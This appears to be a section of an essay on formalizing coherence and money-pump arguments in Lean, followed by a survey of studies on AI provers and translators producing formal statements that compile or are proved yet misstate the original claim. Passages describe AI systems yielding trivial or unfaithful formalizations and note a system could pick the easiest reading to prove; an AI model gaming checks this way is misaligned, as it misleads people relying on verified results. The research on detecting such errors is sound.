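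*An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (Kerber, Lange and Rowat, 2018) lists among a computer's advantages that "it does not make hidden assumptions". This is true of the computer, but the person who writes the acceptance rule can still make a hidden assumption, and it will look like any other definition.

The test needs a limit on what a defender of cyclic preferences may propose as a replacement. Otherwise, the defender could propose an agent that refuses every swap. Such an agent is always safe, so every acceptance rule would count as a stipulation. We should require the replacement to also pass the first three checks. Refusing every swap fails because the myopic professor would no longer lose, and both sides of the dispute about gaps agree that someone who takes every swap he prefers will lose on a cycle.

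The theorem's proponent can also supply the missing argument. For example, an agent with a gap can miss a free cent if it trades only for what it strictly prefers, as the section on the formula showed. This is a good objection to the strict rule, but it isn't part of the theorem, because `Safe` ignores missed gains. If the proponent adds missed gains to the definition of loss, defenders of gaps will propose Petersen's choice rule, which avoids missed gains and keeps the gap. The proponent then needs an argument against letting the agent consider what it has turned down.

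### The reply that every theorem has hypotheses

Shah replied to Thornley that other theorems have hypotheses too, and this reply is often fair. The disagreement about gaps doesn't depend on whether an agent has uncountably many options, so it would be silly to object that `safe_utility` assumes countability. The reply is also fair when an author claims only that an agent that accepts every swap that isn't strictly worse needs a utility function to be safe. But if someone cites the theorem as evidence that agents with gaps lose, the acceptance rule itself is in dispute, and the fact that other theorems have hypotheses is no reason to believe it.

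Authors can at least make the disputed part easy to find by stating it as a named hypothesis, as Li and colleagues do with their unproved steps. For the acceptance rule, we can make `Acc` a variable and add the hypothesis

`hAcc : ∀ x y, Acc x y ↔ ¬ Strict R x y`

The mathematics is the same, but a reader who rejects the rule can now point to the line they reject.

A reader also has to decide what it means for an agent to "accept" a bet or trade. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* divides a Dutch book argument into three premises: a link between attitudes and choices, a mathematical theorem, and the claim that attitudes leading to dominated choices are irrational. A proof assistant can check only the theorem. The essay argues that no version of the link makes both of the other premises plausible, and that money pump arguments have the same problem.

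- Suppose people with certain credences always bet accordingly. Then losing would tell against the credences, but people don't always bet that way.
- Suppose they are very likely to. Someone could have 1,000 incoherent credences, each with an independent 99% chance of producing the matching bet. All 1,000 bets would then occur less than once in 20,000 times.
- Suppose they rationally ought to, or may. The essay calls this self-defeating, because someone with irrational credences ought to correct them instead of betting on them.
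- Suppose they merely have some reason to. Believing that a car is two years old is a reason to pay £5,000 for it, and believing that it has done 200,000 miles is a reason to sell it for £500. Doing both loses £4,500, but there is nothing wrong with holding both beliefs.

The essay's weakest objection to the "ought" version is the charge of self-defeat. You can meet a requirement of the form "if you have these credences, take these bets" by changing your credences instead of taking the bets, so the requirement can be true even when the credences are irrational. The essay's underlying question is still worth asking about `Acc`. If `Acc` means "will accept", the rule is false of many agents with gaps. If it means "may accept", someone still has to argue that merely permitting a loss makes the preferences irrational.

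### Why a prover may prove the wrong theorem

An automatic prover searches for any proof of the formal statement that the kernel will accept. It doesn't use the English claim, and many mistakes in formalizing that claim make the statement easier to prove. Suppose an AI system writes 100 Lean versions of a hard theorem, of which 90 are correct and 10 are accidentally trivial. If a prover proves all 10 trivial versions and 5 of the correct ones, two thirds of the proofs are of the wrong theorem, even though only a tenth of the statements were wrong.

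AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, found a trivial solution to a draft of Erdős Problem 918. The draft required certain graphs to have a chromatic number of exactly ℵ₀, where an original source has "at most ℵ₀". *Formal Conjectures* reports that inspecting automatic proofs and disproofs mainly turns up badly stated problems. Its contributors have fixed 291 of them. In 48% of these, the formal version misrepresented the text, for example by leaving out a hypothesis. In another 35%, the writer had missed a subtlety of Lean, such as the fact that its natural numbers include zero.

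An audit of 100 statements from the collection found at least 14 that didn't match their source. Of these, seven were still valid problems no easier than the original, four were unprovable as stated, and three were weaker than intended. People wrote the early statements by hand and AI tools helped with most of the recent ones, so these figures don't measure AI systems alone.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had eight AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and two language models each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the original. For every system, more translations compiled than counted as faithful, with gaps of 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points. The gap was largest for a GPT-5.2 agent with tools, for which 87.2% of translations compiled and 57.7% counted as faithful.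 Human reviewers examined all 67 of the agent's translations that compiled but were rejected, and confirmed 54 as errors.

One of these errors involved a statement about sets of matrices that contain all their products and inverses. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore met the hypotheses, which made the formal statement false. Other systems produced tautologies, or hypotheses that nothing could satisfy.

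When GPT-5.2 could see Lean's error messages, it wrote more statements that passed, but also many more that looked convincing and failed. Without tools, it wrote 54 statements that compiled, and 45 of them passed. With error messages, 203 compiled and 127 passed, so the number that compiled but failed rose from 9 to 76.

Newer models do much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote translations that compiled for about 95% of the statements, and GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted 83% from each model. AI models then reviewed the 54 rejected translations and classified only 4 as real errors. But Opus 5.5 took part in that review, and nobody checked the translations GPT-5.2 had accepted.

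A faithful translation of a false claim should also be false. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) took 12,784 reasoning steps from solutions that human experts had marked as correct, and used a language model to make an invalid version of each. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and a prover tried to prove or refute the results. The four systems built for translation often turned invalid steps into provable statements. Goedel, the best of them at keeping valid steps valid, did this most on the three harder sets of problems. The four general-purpose models did it much less.

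In one example, a correct step involved a number x with 3ˣ = 5. After the researchers made the step wrong by changing a 45 to a 51, the Kimina system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false conclusion followed from an impossible hypothesis. The first check, which requires exhibiting an x that meets the hypotheses, would have exposed the mistake.

Some tests for bad statements use the prover itself. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) uses problems that have a single correct answer. If Lean accepts proofs for two different answers, the formal statement must be wrong. This test found errors in 5.4% of the statements in one experiment and flagged 1.8% of the problems in a separate screening of statements written by GPT-5.6 Sol. For a coherence theorem, we could have the prover try to prove both "every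 course ends in loss" and "no course ends in loss". Both can be true only if there are no courses, so proving both would show that the theorem is vacuous.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) instead compares what a formal statement implies, and what implies it, with what one would expect from the English. On the paper's own benchmark of 2,183 pairs of English and Lean statements, this method caught 89.6% of the unfaithful pairs, compared with 63.3% for a language model acting as judge. It wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful pairs.

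All these methods look for differences between the Lean and the English claim, which isn't always precise. When Kevin Barreto announced Aristotle's proof of Erdős Problem 728 in January 2026, the posted problem was vague and nobody was sure what Erdős had meant, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026). The coherence claim is at least as vague, so a system that has to formalise and prove it can choose the easiest reading to prove. It could put completeness into the agent's type, or use the not-worse rule.

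`safe_utility` would pass even a perfect test of faithfulness, because the English sentence already includes the rule that the agent accepts any swap that isn't strictly worse, and the Lean version translates it well. The only way to find out how much depends on that rule is to replace it.
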